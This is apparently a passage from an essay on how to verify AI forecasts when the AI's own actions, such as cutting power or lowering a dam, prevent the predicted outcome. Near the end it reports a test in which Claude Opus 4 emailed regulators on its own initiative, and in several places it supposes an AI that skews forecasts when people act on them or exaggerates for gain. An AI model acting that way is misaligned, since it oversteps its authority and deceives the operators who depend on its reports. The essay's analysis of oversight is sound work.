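The probabilities cancel, so a forecaster gains nothing by steering the choice. In the earlier repair example, the forecaster did better by giving method A too low a forecast, so that the company used method B. Suppose the company now uses the method with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. With the weights, an honest forecaster's expected score is −0.25 for A and −0.19 for B, or −0.44 in total. The misleading forecaster gets −0.34 for A and the same score for B, or −0.53 in total. Without the weights, the misleading forecaster would still do better, with an expected score of −0.20 against −0.24.

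Chen and colleagues prove that such a scheme exists only if every action has some chance of being taken. If the company never uses method A, two experts who disagree only about A will see the same results, and no score based on those results can favour the one who is right.

A tiny chance of choosing an action is enough for the proof but gives poor estimates. If each of 100 lines with an 80% risk has a 5% chance of staying on, the weighted estimate has a standard error of about 39 percentage points, compared with about 10 points if the chance is 50%. Payments also become erratic, because the score for an action with a 1% chance is multiplied by 100. Chen and colleagues show that the most a decision-maker might have to pay grows without limit as the chance approaches zero.

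The company also has to know the probabilities, which it does if it draws lots. If a human operator decides by judgement, somebody has to estimate them, and Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether any estimate would keep the scoring method sound.

A more practical objection is that people may not follow through on the random draw. A manager who has just learned which of two developers is faster must sometimes hire the slower one, which Chen and colleagues call "simply not credible behavior". *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) offers an alternative in which the manager pays one expert to recommend an action and never has to choose at random. This can produce a good decision, but it leaves no forecast about the rejected action to check. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that randomising in lending would mean assigning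 interest rates by chance to see who repays, which regulation does not currently allow.

### Running the system silently first

Before the AI gets control of the switch, the company can let it forecast for a year without anyone seeing or using its forecasts. No action follows an alarm, so the company can later check which lines burned without intervention. Out of 100 lines with an 80% forecast, about 80 will burn if the AI is accurate and 16 if it is alarmist. The company can calculate the Brier score, calibration and AUC as usual. If the AI is accurate, 72 of those fires were preventable, but the households are no worse off than before the AI existed.

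The company has to store the forecasts where nobody can alter them. It also has to keep them from the operators, because an operator who sees an 80% forecast will probably cut the power.

A silent year's result applies to the version of the AI that ran and the conditions that year. Both can change, and the heart-surgery model described earlier became much less accurate within ten years. Using the AI can also change the risk. If the company trims fewer trees because it expects the AI to cut the power in time, a line's risk may rise from 80% to 90%. A silent year, like a test on historical data, could also miss an AI that skews its forecasts only when people act on them.

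Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues deal with drift by drawing a new holdout set shortly before every update, so the data are recent. For the power lines, withholding a few actions each year would keep the evidence from the silent year up to date, but some households would again be worse off.

### Trials of access to the system

A company can also randomise who gets the AI. In a cluster-randomised trial, whole groups such as hospitals or electricity districts are randomly assigned access, and researchers compare their results with those of groups without it. Randomising whole groups helps because using the system in one case can affect other cases. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues note that doctors may learn how a risk score behaves and apply that knowledge to patients who have no score. They suggest that different doctors could treat the patients with scores and those without.

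For the power lines, such a trial would distinguish between the two AIs that had identical records. Districts with either AI have 53 fires per 1,000 lines. Similar districts without an AI have about 125 in the accurate AI's trial and 61 in the alarmist AI's. Access to the accurate AI therefore prevents about 72 fires per 1,000 lines, and access to the alarmist AI prevents 8.

This measures the benefit of the whole arrangement, not the accuracy of the forecasts. Eight fewer fires per 100 alarms could mean the risk was 16% and cuts prevent half the fires, or the risk was 80% and they prevent one in ten. Ansari and colleagues make the same point about hospitals, where an accurate model may fail to improve outcomes because clinicians don't trust it or have no effective treatment. The company could find out which explanation is right by running the AI silently in the districts without access and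 scoring its forecasts there.

For patients, benefit usually matters more than accuracy. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* notes that several medical guidelines and reviews treat good accuracy in a validation study as reason enough to adopt a model. In the earlier example, a trial at several cancer centres would have revealed the extra deaths that the AUC did not reflect.

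Trials like these need many groups, because cases in the same group tend to have similar outcomes. For example, a single storm can ignite lines all over a district. If each district has $m$ lines with a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the effective sample size is the total number of lines divided by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. For 20 districts of 1,000 lines each and a correlation of only 0.01, the divisor is about 11, so 20,000 lines provide about as much information as 1,800 independent ones.

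### Learning from lenient decision-makers

When nobody is willing to randomise, researchers can look for cases in which somebody chose not to act. Bail decisions are the best-known example. The court learns whether a defendant would miss a court date only if the judge releases them before trial. An algorithm may rate a jailed defendant as safe, but there is no outcome to test that rating against. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in a 2017 paper of that title.

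We can't infer what the jailed defendants would have done from what the released ones did, because judges may have seen something in the courtroom that the records lack. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson discusses an extreme case of this bias in a betting market. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads, and otherwise always lands tails. Traders learn which kind coin B is before the market closes, and the organisers then flip whichever coin has the higher price. Coin B will land heads almost every time they flip it, because they flip it only when traders know that it will. Hanson agrees that prices in such a market are misleading, and notes that prices conditional on the decision being made at random avoid the problem.

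Lakkaraju and colleagues get around part of the difficulty by making use of differences in how lenient judges are. In a simple example, two judges each receive 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss their court dates. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss theirs. Researchers then have the algorithm pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to detain. If 7 of those 10 missed their dates, the other 80 include only 11 who did. The algorithm has then done better than the strict judge at the same release rate, and the court observed every outcome used in the calculation.

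In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied related methods to New York City and estimated that using an algorithm's ranking to decide whom to release could reduce crime substantially without jailing more people. Comparisons between judges depend on the judges having similar defendants, which is plausible if courts assign cases more or less at random. These comparisons also provide no evidence about defendants whom even the most lenient judge would jail.

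The power-line company could learn in the same way from operators who ignore alarms at different rates. When one AI controls every switch and applies the same threshold, no operator is more lenient than another. The company could create that difference by setting a higher threshold in randomly chosen districts, which would be another form of withheld action.

A fixed threshold leaves some evidence about forecasts close to it. If the AI cuts the power at a forecast of 50%, lines at 49% stay on and should burn about half the time. Comparing them with nearly identical lines at 51% also shows how well the cuts work. But Mendler-Dünner and colleagues caution that such a comparison is reliable only near the threshold unless researchers make further assumptions. An AI could be accurate at 49% and still forecast 80% for lines whose true risk is 55%.

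Measurement errors can also help. If one of two equally windy power lines has a wind gauge that reads slightly high, the AI may cut power to that line and leave the other on. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues explain that researchers can use such errors to find the effect of a forecast if they know enough about how the errors arise.

### Why rare catastrophes defeat most of these methods

All of these methods depend on seeing enough events. When a risk is small, even a long quiet period proves little. If an event has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the risk, with 95% confidence, of about

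$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A hundred trials without an event are compatible with any risk up to about 3%. To show that a dam's yearly chance of collapse is below 1 in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 dam-years without a collapse, such as 1,000 similar dams observed for 30 years.

By the same rule, if an AI forecasts a catastrophe with probability $p$, refuting the forecast requires withholding action in about $3/p$ cases and seeing no catastrophe. If the AI is right, those cases will produce about $p \times 3/p = 3$ catastrophes, however small $p$ is. A forecast of 1% takes 300 cases to refute. Stopping at the first catastrophe would limit the damage, but if the AI is right, there is still a 95% chance of having one. Refuting a higher forecast takes fewer cases. If two dams each had an 80% risk of failing, both would hold only 4% of the time, but that test would be unacceptable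 too.

Trials that give only some groups access to the AI are no better at showing what would have happened. If 1,000 dams each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of collapsing per year and the AI halves that chance, the expected number of collapses falls from 0.1 to 0.05 a year. A lifetime of records would probably be too little to detect the difference reliably. If the danger threatens the whole world at once, there is no second group for comparison.

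### Evidence that survives prevention

Some evidence about the AI's forecasts remains even when its action prevents the disaster every time. A disaster usually develops in stages, and the AI can forecast the early stages separately. Say it gives the dam an 80% chance of collapse because it expects a 90% chance that leakage will double by Tuesday and, if that happens, an 89% chance that the dam will collapse. An independent engineer gives the doubling only a 30% chance. If the leakage doubles, an observer who trusted both equally should now be 75% confident in the AI's account of the leak, and the operators can still lower the water to prevent a collapse.

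Leaks are also far more common than collapses, so an AI could build an ordinary track record of forecasting them at hundreds of dams. The forecasts must be about something that happens before the action takes effect, as the short-term COVID-19 forecasts were. They don't test the last stage, so an AI could be excellent at predicting leaks and still overestimate how often a leak brings down a dam.

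Inspection can show whether the defect was there. After cutting the power, the company can send independent engineers to look for worn clamps and overhanging branches before anyone repairs the line. A fair comparison also requires inspecting a random sample of lines without alarms. If 90 of 100 flagged lines have a serious fault and only 10 of 100 others do, the AI is detecting real faults. But not every fault would start a fire, just as most of the date errors that Anderson found at Cambridge would have done little harm. Testing the worn clamps in a wind tunnel, as programmers tested software with the clock set forward, would show how many throw sparks.

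Delaying the action also provides evidence. If the danger is spread evenly over an eight-hour night, a line with an 80% risk has about an 18% chance of burning in the first hour, and a line with a 16% risk has about a 2% chance. Waiting an hour before cutting 20 randomly chosen lines would lead to about 3.6 fires in that hour if the AI is accurate and 0.4 if it is alarmist. If the AI is accurate, this causes roughly as many fires as leaving five lines on all night, but each line faces an 18% risk instead of 80%. For a single dam, though, even a short delay could be fatal.

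Partial action may be safer there. The operators could lower the water by a quarter, measure how the leakage and the pressure inside the dam respond, and compare the readings with what the AI and the independent engineer each predicted. If the pressure barely falls when the AI predicted a steep drop, its model of the dam is wrong in some respect. If the pressure falls as the AI predicted, that supports the model at the water levels tested. The operators would still have to extrapolate the chance of collapse at the original level, as in the "world avoided" simulations of the ozone layer, and how reliable that estimate is depends on how well engineers understand the physics of the dam.

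## Whether a track record can justify letting an AI act

An AI's track record is often the only evidence available to the people affected by its actions. Households can count fires and power cuts, but they can't run a trial or study the wind data. The argument that such a record is not enough has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A good record can justify relying on a forecaster, even for people who don't understand its methods.
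2. It does so only if an unreliable forecaster would probably have had a different record.
3. An AI that acts on its forecasts would often have had the same record if it were unreliable.
4. The record of such an AI therefore does not, on its own, justify letting it act further.

### Trusting a forecaster without understanding it

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argues that laypeople can sometimes have grounds for trusting experts, contrary to the philosopher John Hardwig's view that such trust is necessarily blind. Jurors who did not see a crime can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and how good the witness's eyesight is. Someone resting with closed eyes may believe a stranger who calls out the colours of passing cars, but should stop on discovering that the stranger is blindfolded. A forecasting record can allow a similar check, because households can count how many predicted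 fires happened without knowing how the AI predicted them.

Evidence of this kind has to depend on whether the forecaster is right. Goldman shows this with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but their agreement adds nothing to his word, because they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong. The same reasoning applies to records:

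$$\frac{P(\text{reliable} \mid \text{record})}{P(\text{unreliable} \mid \text{record})} = \frac{P(\text{reliable})}{P(\text{unreliable})} \times \frac{P(\text{record} \mid \text{reliable})}{P(\text{record} \mid \text{unreliable})}.$$

The last fraction was 149 when the company left five lines on and four of them burned. It was 1 for the year with 100 attempted cuts and 8 fires, so a household should be as confident in the AI after that year as it was before.

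The third premise includes the word "often" because fires the AI fails to predict are still visible and can count against it. A good result on the lines it leaves switched on shows only that it recognises safe ones. Perdomo points out that when forecasts affect outcomes, the outcomes can look as if they had been drawn from the forecaster's own probabilities. An onlooker may then conclude that the forecaster has no influence and is "just a great predictor".

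### A record earned as an adviser

The company might reply that the AI proved accurate before it controlled the switch. If it ran silently for a year, or if operators ignored enough of its warnings, the record from that time does separate accurate forecasters from alarmist ones. This is the best answer to the argument, but it relies on that earlier record, not the one from when the AI controlled the switch.

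However, an adviser's record covers only part of the job. The operator who received the warnings also decided whether a hospital served by the line could manage without electricity, and the AI's accuracy in predicting fires is no evidence that it would make that decision well.

The evidence also becomes weaker over time. Suppose an observer is 99% sure that the AI is accurate when it takes control, and that each year there is a 10% chance that new software, equipment or weather patterns make it unreliable without anyone noticing. After five years she should be only about 58% sure, since 0.99 × 0.9⁵ is 0.58. Five years of power cuts with few fires would not restore her confidence.

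There is less new evidence when the AI acts more often. The following figures assume 1,000 lines a year with a true risk of 80%. The standard error is how far an estimate of that risk, based on the lines left on, would typically be off by chance.

| Share of lines the AI cuts | Lines left on | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 1.8 percentage points |
| 90% | 100 | 4 percentage points |
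| 99% | 10 | 13 percentage points |
| 100% | 0 | No estimate |

The table assumes that the lines left on are typical, but they are more likely to be the ones the AI could not reach. The company may also extend the AI's authority because of a quiet record. If it lowers the threshold for a cut from 50% to 20%, lines with forecasts between those figures lose power too, and the company can no longer check those forecasts. The AI then has more authority and a longer record of apparent success, but the company has less evidence about its accuracy.

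### Forecasting tournaments in 2026

Another reply is that the AI forecasts accurately on questions it cannot influence. AI systems improved quickly on such questions in 2026. In the spring, Metaculus, a forecasting website, compared a team of AI forecasters with ten professional human forecasters on 99 questions. The human team won by 1.25 points, which could be due to chance. It had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI.

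In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on statistical extrapolation.

On 5 September an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants had forecast outcomes over about four months, including the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang estimated that building the winning system took him less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars. The human entrants may not have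 been the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies, compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches.

Some of this accuracy may come from other forecasters. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and entrants can see the market's price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculated that 442 entrants had scored worse than that price by August, and that none had clearly beaten it after allowing for the number of tests. The superforecasters had not clearly beaten it either. A program that repeated the price would therefore have outscored most of the field without adding any information. An AI forecasting whether a particular power line will start a fire tonight would have no market price to copy.

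The forecasters' lack of influence may not last. *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that the co-founder of Mantic, an AI forecasting company, thinks its forecasts are probably already having a small effect on events because customers trade on them. Such trading could affect the answer to a question about the price of oil, but not one about the weather.

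Even so, the tournaments are good evidence of general forecasting ability. An unskilled system would be very unlikely to do well on so many questions, so an observer should trust a system with such results more than one without them. How much more depends on whether the skill carries over to rare dangers and to the effects of the AI's own actions.

### From predicting events to preventing them

A system that is good at ordinary forecasts may be worse at forecasting what would happen if somebody acted. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* recounts a conversation with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, who had tested AI systems about a year earlier on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The staff expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters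 on such questions.

Even a sensible answer to a conditional question can mislead someone who has to decide. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes asking Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause more than $1 billion in damage if the United States legislated a pause in training advanced AI, and if it didn't. The answers were about 62% with a pause and 8% without one. According to the model's explanation, Congress would probably pass such a law only after a severe shock that could also bring the damage, so the higher figure did not mean that a pause would cause it.

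The same mistake is possible with power lines. If a company has always cut the power on the windiest nights, its records may show more fires on those nights, and an AI could wrongly conclude that the cuts cause fires.

Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, looked for this mistake in four models that forecast series of numbers, unlike the language models in the tournaments. In the simulated data, a common cause drove both a control setting and an outcome, as wind drives both power cuts and fires. Bai asked each model how the outcome would change if somebody altered the setting. A model that had learned the real effect would give the same answer whether its input history contained the common cause or random settings.

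When the common cause was hidden, the two answers differed by 0.57 to 0.95 on average, on a scale where the true effect was 1. Gaps of 0.40 to 0.78 remained even when Bai supplied the common cause and its future values, which were enough to work out the effect. Brief extra training on simulated interventions then removed 52% to 61% of the gap and lowered ordinary forecasting accuracy by 1% to 3%. Developers can therefore reduce the problem, but good forecasts alone don't show that they have done so.

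In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) tested how well language models forecast the effects of interventions in a strategy game. The researchers copied a saved game, changed one thing and let the game continue to see what happened. Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions about the game. On questions about what would happen after one civilisation became a republic, its score rose to 0.360, which is worse than always forecasting 50%. Lee and colleagues describe these tests as demonstrations, so the result is a warning rather than a measure of how today's systems perform.

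Rare dangers raise a further problem. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable models made worse forecasts of fast growth that might suddenly stop. On pre-vaccine US measles outbreaks, the more capable models did better two weeks ahead but worse 16 to 20 weeks ahead. In their highest estimates, the models extended the early growth, but the outbreaks peaked and declined. Telling the models what they were forecasting fixed this for COVID-19 but not for hyperinflation.

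Scores on yes-or-no questions, which are common in forecasting tests, did not reveal the flaw because they record only whether a number passes a threshold, not how far a forecast overshoots it. An AI with this flaw could do well in tournaments and still exaggerate how bad an epidemic would become. If a government then closed schools, the exaggeration would be hard to detect.

Forecasters also have few precedents for rare events. In *Myth of the AI Oracle*, Brenner (2026) recalls that CIA analysts wrongly concluded in 1962 that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles in Cuba, because it had never done anything like that before. He expects systems trained on historical data to make the same kind of error. Since human analysts made it too, the example is a reason to distrust any forecaster's general track record in unprecedented cases, whether the forecaster is a human or an AI.

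### When total harm has fallen

Simply comparing the number of fires before and after the AI took over can be misleading, which weakens any argument that its forecasts don't need to be accurate as long as fires have become rarer. Companies often buy safety systems after a bad year. If a district usually has about 125 fires a year and buys the AI after a year with 180, the number will probably fall the next year even if the AI does nothing.

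A real fall in the number of fires also doesn't show whether the power cuts prevented more harm than they caused. Suppose one fire does as much harm as ten cuts. The accurate AI makes 100 cuts and prevents 72 fires, which would have done as much harm as 720 cuts. The alarmist AI also makes 100 cuts but prevents only 8 fires, which would have done as much harm as 80 cuts, so it leaves its district worse off even though it makes fires rarer.

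If a randomised trial shows that the AI's actions do more good than harm, the company has good reason to keep it in that role, even if its forecasts are badly calibrated. The objection to track records doesn't apply here, because the trial provides the comparison that the track record lacked. But the result applies only to the action the company tested, so it would not justify letting the AI order evacuations, which are far more disruptive than a night without electricity.

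### Doctors and engineers

People already trust professionals whose successes nobody can see, such as an engineer who prevents a collapse or a doctor who prevents a stroke. It may seem unfair to demand more of an AI.

But trust in these professions depends on more than good outcomes. Engineers load beams until they break, and other engineers check their calculations. Medical researchers compare treated patients with untreated ones, so a doctor can rely on evidence from people she never met. Goldman treats qualifications as a sign that other experts agree someone has mastered the field. An AI could earn trust the same way if independent engineers tested the faults it reports and researchers ran trials of its actions.

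Professions that lacked such evidence took credit for successes they could not verify. Doctors bled patients for some two thousand years. Many patients recovered, as they would have anyway, and their doctors credited the bleeding. If some professionals today have no better evidence, people should trust them less, and their example is no reason to trust an AI more.

An AI also differs from a doctor in scale. A patient who doubts one doctor can ask another, who may have trained elsewhere and may disagree. But if the same AI controls the switches in every district, a second copy will repeat the first one's mistakes, so its agreement is no more informative than agreement among the guru's followers.

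### What could supplement the record

An explanation gives other people something to check. If the AI gives a worn clamp as the reason for a cut, an engineer can examine the clamp. In FutureSearch's example, a careful reader could tell from the explanation that the forecast of 62% did not mean what it appeared to mean.

A sensible explanation doesn't guarantee a sensible forecast. Merrill and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to continue a series of Brazilian prices from the 1980s. It wrote that a currency reform could stop the inflation, but it still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high. Households could easily find such an explanation convincing, but it is useful only if someone checks its claims against evidence that did not come from the AI.

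Outside custody means an independent body stores the forecasts and logs as the AI produces them, so the company can't delete embarrassing forecasts and the AI can't revise a warning after the event. This prevents tampering, but it doesn't help anyone tell an accurate AI from an alarmist one. The custodian would also need its own wind gauges and inspectors, because reviewers who see only what the AI reports will tend to agree with it whether it is right or wrong.

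Reversible actions limit the damage from a mistake. The company can restore the power in the morning but can't put back a forest it has felled. A reversible action can still do serious harm, since a night without electricity can kill someone who depends on a ventilator. Reversible actions can also be harder to forecast. FutureSearch treats a forecast as a prediction of a decision's effects only if the decision is hard to undo, because otherwise the forecaster must guess what people will decide later. The company could avoid much of this difficulty by fixing the length of each power cut in advance and asking for a forecast of that exact action.

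Consent can justify some actions even if nobody can check the forecasts. Households could agree in advance to a rule that lets the AI cut the power when its forecast of a fire reaches 50%, on at most five nights a year, with compensation for each cut. They would be accepting the rule and the outages it allows without endorsing each forecast. A single household can't have a veto if its refusal would expose the neighbours to fire, so an elected council might have to agree for everyone. The council's agreement would do little to justify the cuts if it wrongly believed that a year with few fires had proved the AI accurate.

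An appeal is usually too slow to stop a power cut that begins within the hour. Afterwards, a panel can't determine whether the line would have burned, so whichever side had to prove its case, the household or the company, would always lose. The panel could instead ask whether the AI used correct information and followed the agreed rule. A household might show, for example, that the company had trimmed the trees the week before and the AI was using an old photograph.

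European data protection law already gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions about them. But it covers only decisions based on personal data, so it probably wouldn't cover a decision to cut power based on wind and vegetation.

For slower decisions, such as a plan to disconnect a line for the whole dry season, households could appeal before it takes effect. Each successful appeal would leave a line on and provide a little new evidence. The evidence would be skewed towards lines that seemed safe to the panel, and the households would be taking the risk at their own request.

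### When there is no time to check

Waiting for better evidence can be disastrous. Suppose the AI forecasts an 80% chance that the dam will collapse this month and recommends lowering the water tonight. As before, an observer thinks the AI is equally likely to be accurate or alarmist. Lowering the water would cut the risk by 72 percentage points if the AI is accurate and by 8 if it is alarmist, an average of 40. If a collapse would kill 1,000 people, lowering the water saves 400 lives in expectation, so it is clearly worth doing even though the observer has learned nothing from the AI's record.

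Requiring human approval doesn't remove the danger, because a person who can reject a false alarm can also reject a correct warning. Brenner argues that people will not want to leave the most consequential decisions to machines alone. But he also describes Israel's head of military intelligence in 1973, who was certain that Egypt would not attack across the Suez Canal despite ample evidence that it would.

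An AI that exaggerates would also call for immediate action, and would do so more often. Suppose that in one month out of 120, the dam is in real danger, with an 80% chance of collapse. An accurate AI warns only in that month, while an extreme alarmist warns every month. If the observer initially considers the two equally likely and receives a warning in the first month, she should now give the AI less than a 1% chance of being the accurate one. She should put the risk of collapse at about 1.3%, not 80%. That might still justify lowering the water, but not evacuating the valley every month.

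By the same reasoning, an AI that has monitored the dam for five years without a single warning can't be the kind that warns every month, so its first warning deserves much more attention. But the AI could still be one that exaggerates rarely, or that waits until exaggerating would gain it something.

The operators can settle part of this before an emergency. They might let the AI lower the water by a quarter without approval, at most twice a year, and have a person review each decision within a day. A system that often overstates the danger would soon use up its allowance. An accurate system could also run out in an unusually dangerous year, so people would sometimes die because of the limit.

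AI agents have already taken part in urgent preventive action. In July 2025 Google announced that its agent Big Sleep had found a flaw that attackers were preparing to exploit in SQLite, a widely used database program. Google's analysts had seen signs of the preparations, the agent located the flaw, and a repair followed. Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled such an attack. Outsiders could confirm the flaw by examining the code, but they couldn't confirm that the attack would have happened. The signs of it had, however, come from people rather than from the agent.

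In the safety document for its model Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took drastic steps when its instructions encouraged boldness. In one test, it worked for an invented drug company, found signs that staff were planning to submit falsified trial data, and emailed American regulators to warn them. Nobody could check its prediction, because the company did not exist. Anthropic cautioned that such behaviour could go wrong if a user gave the model incomplete or misleading information. At a real company, investigators could have examined the trial data, but once regulators had stepped in, nobody could have learned whether the staff would otherwise have submitted it.
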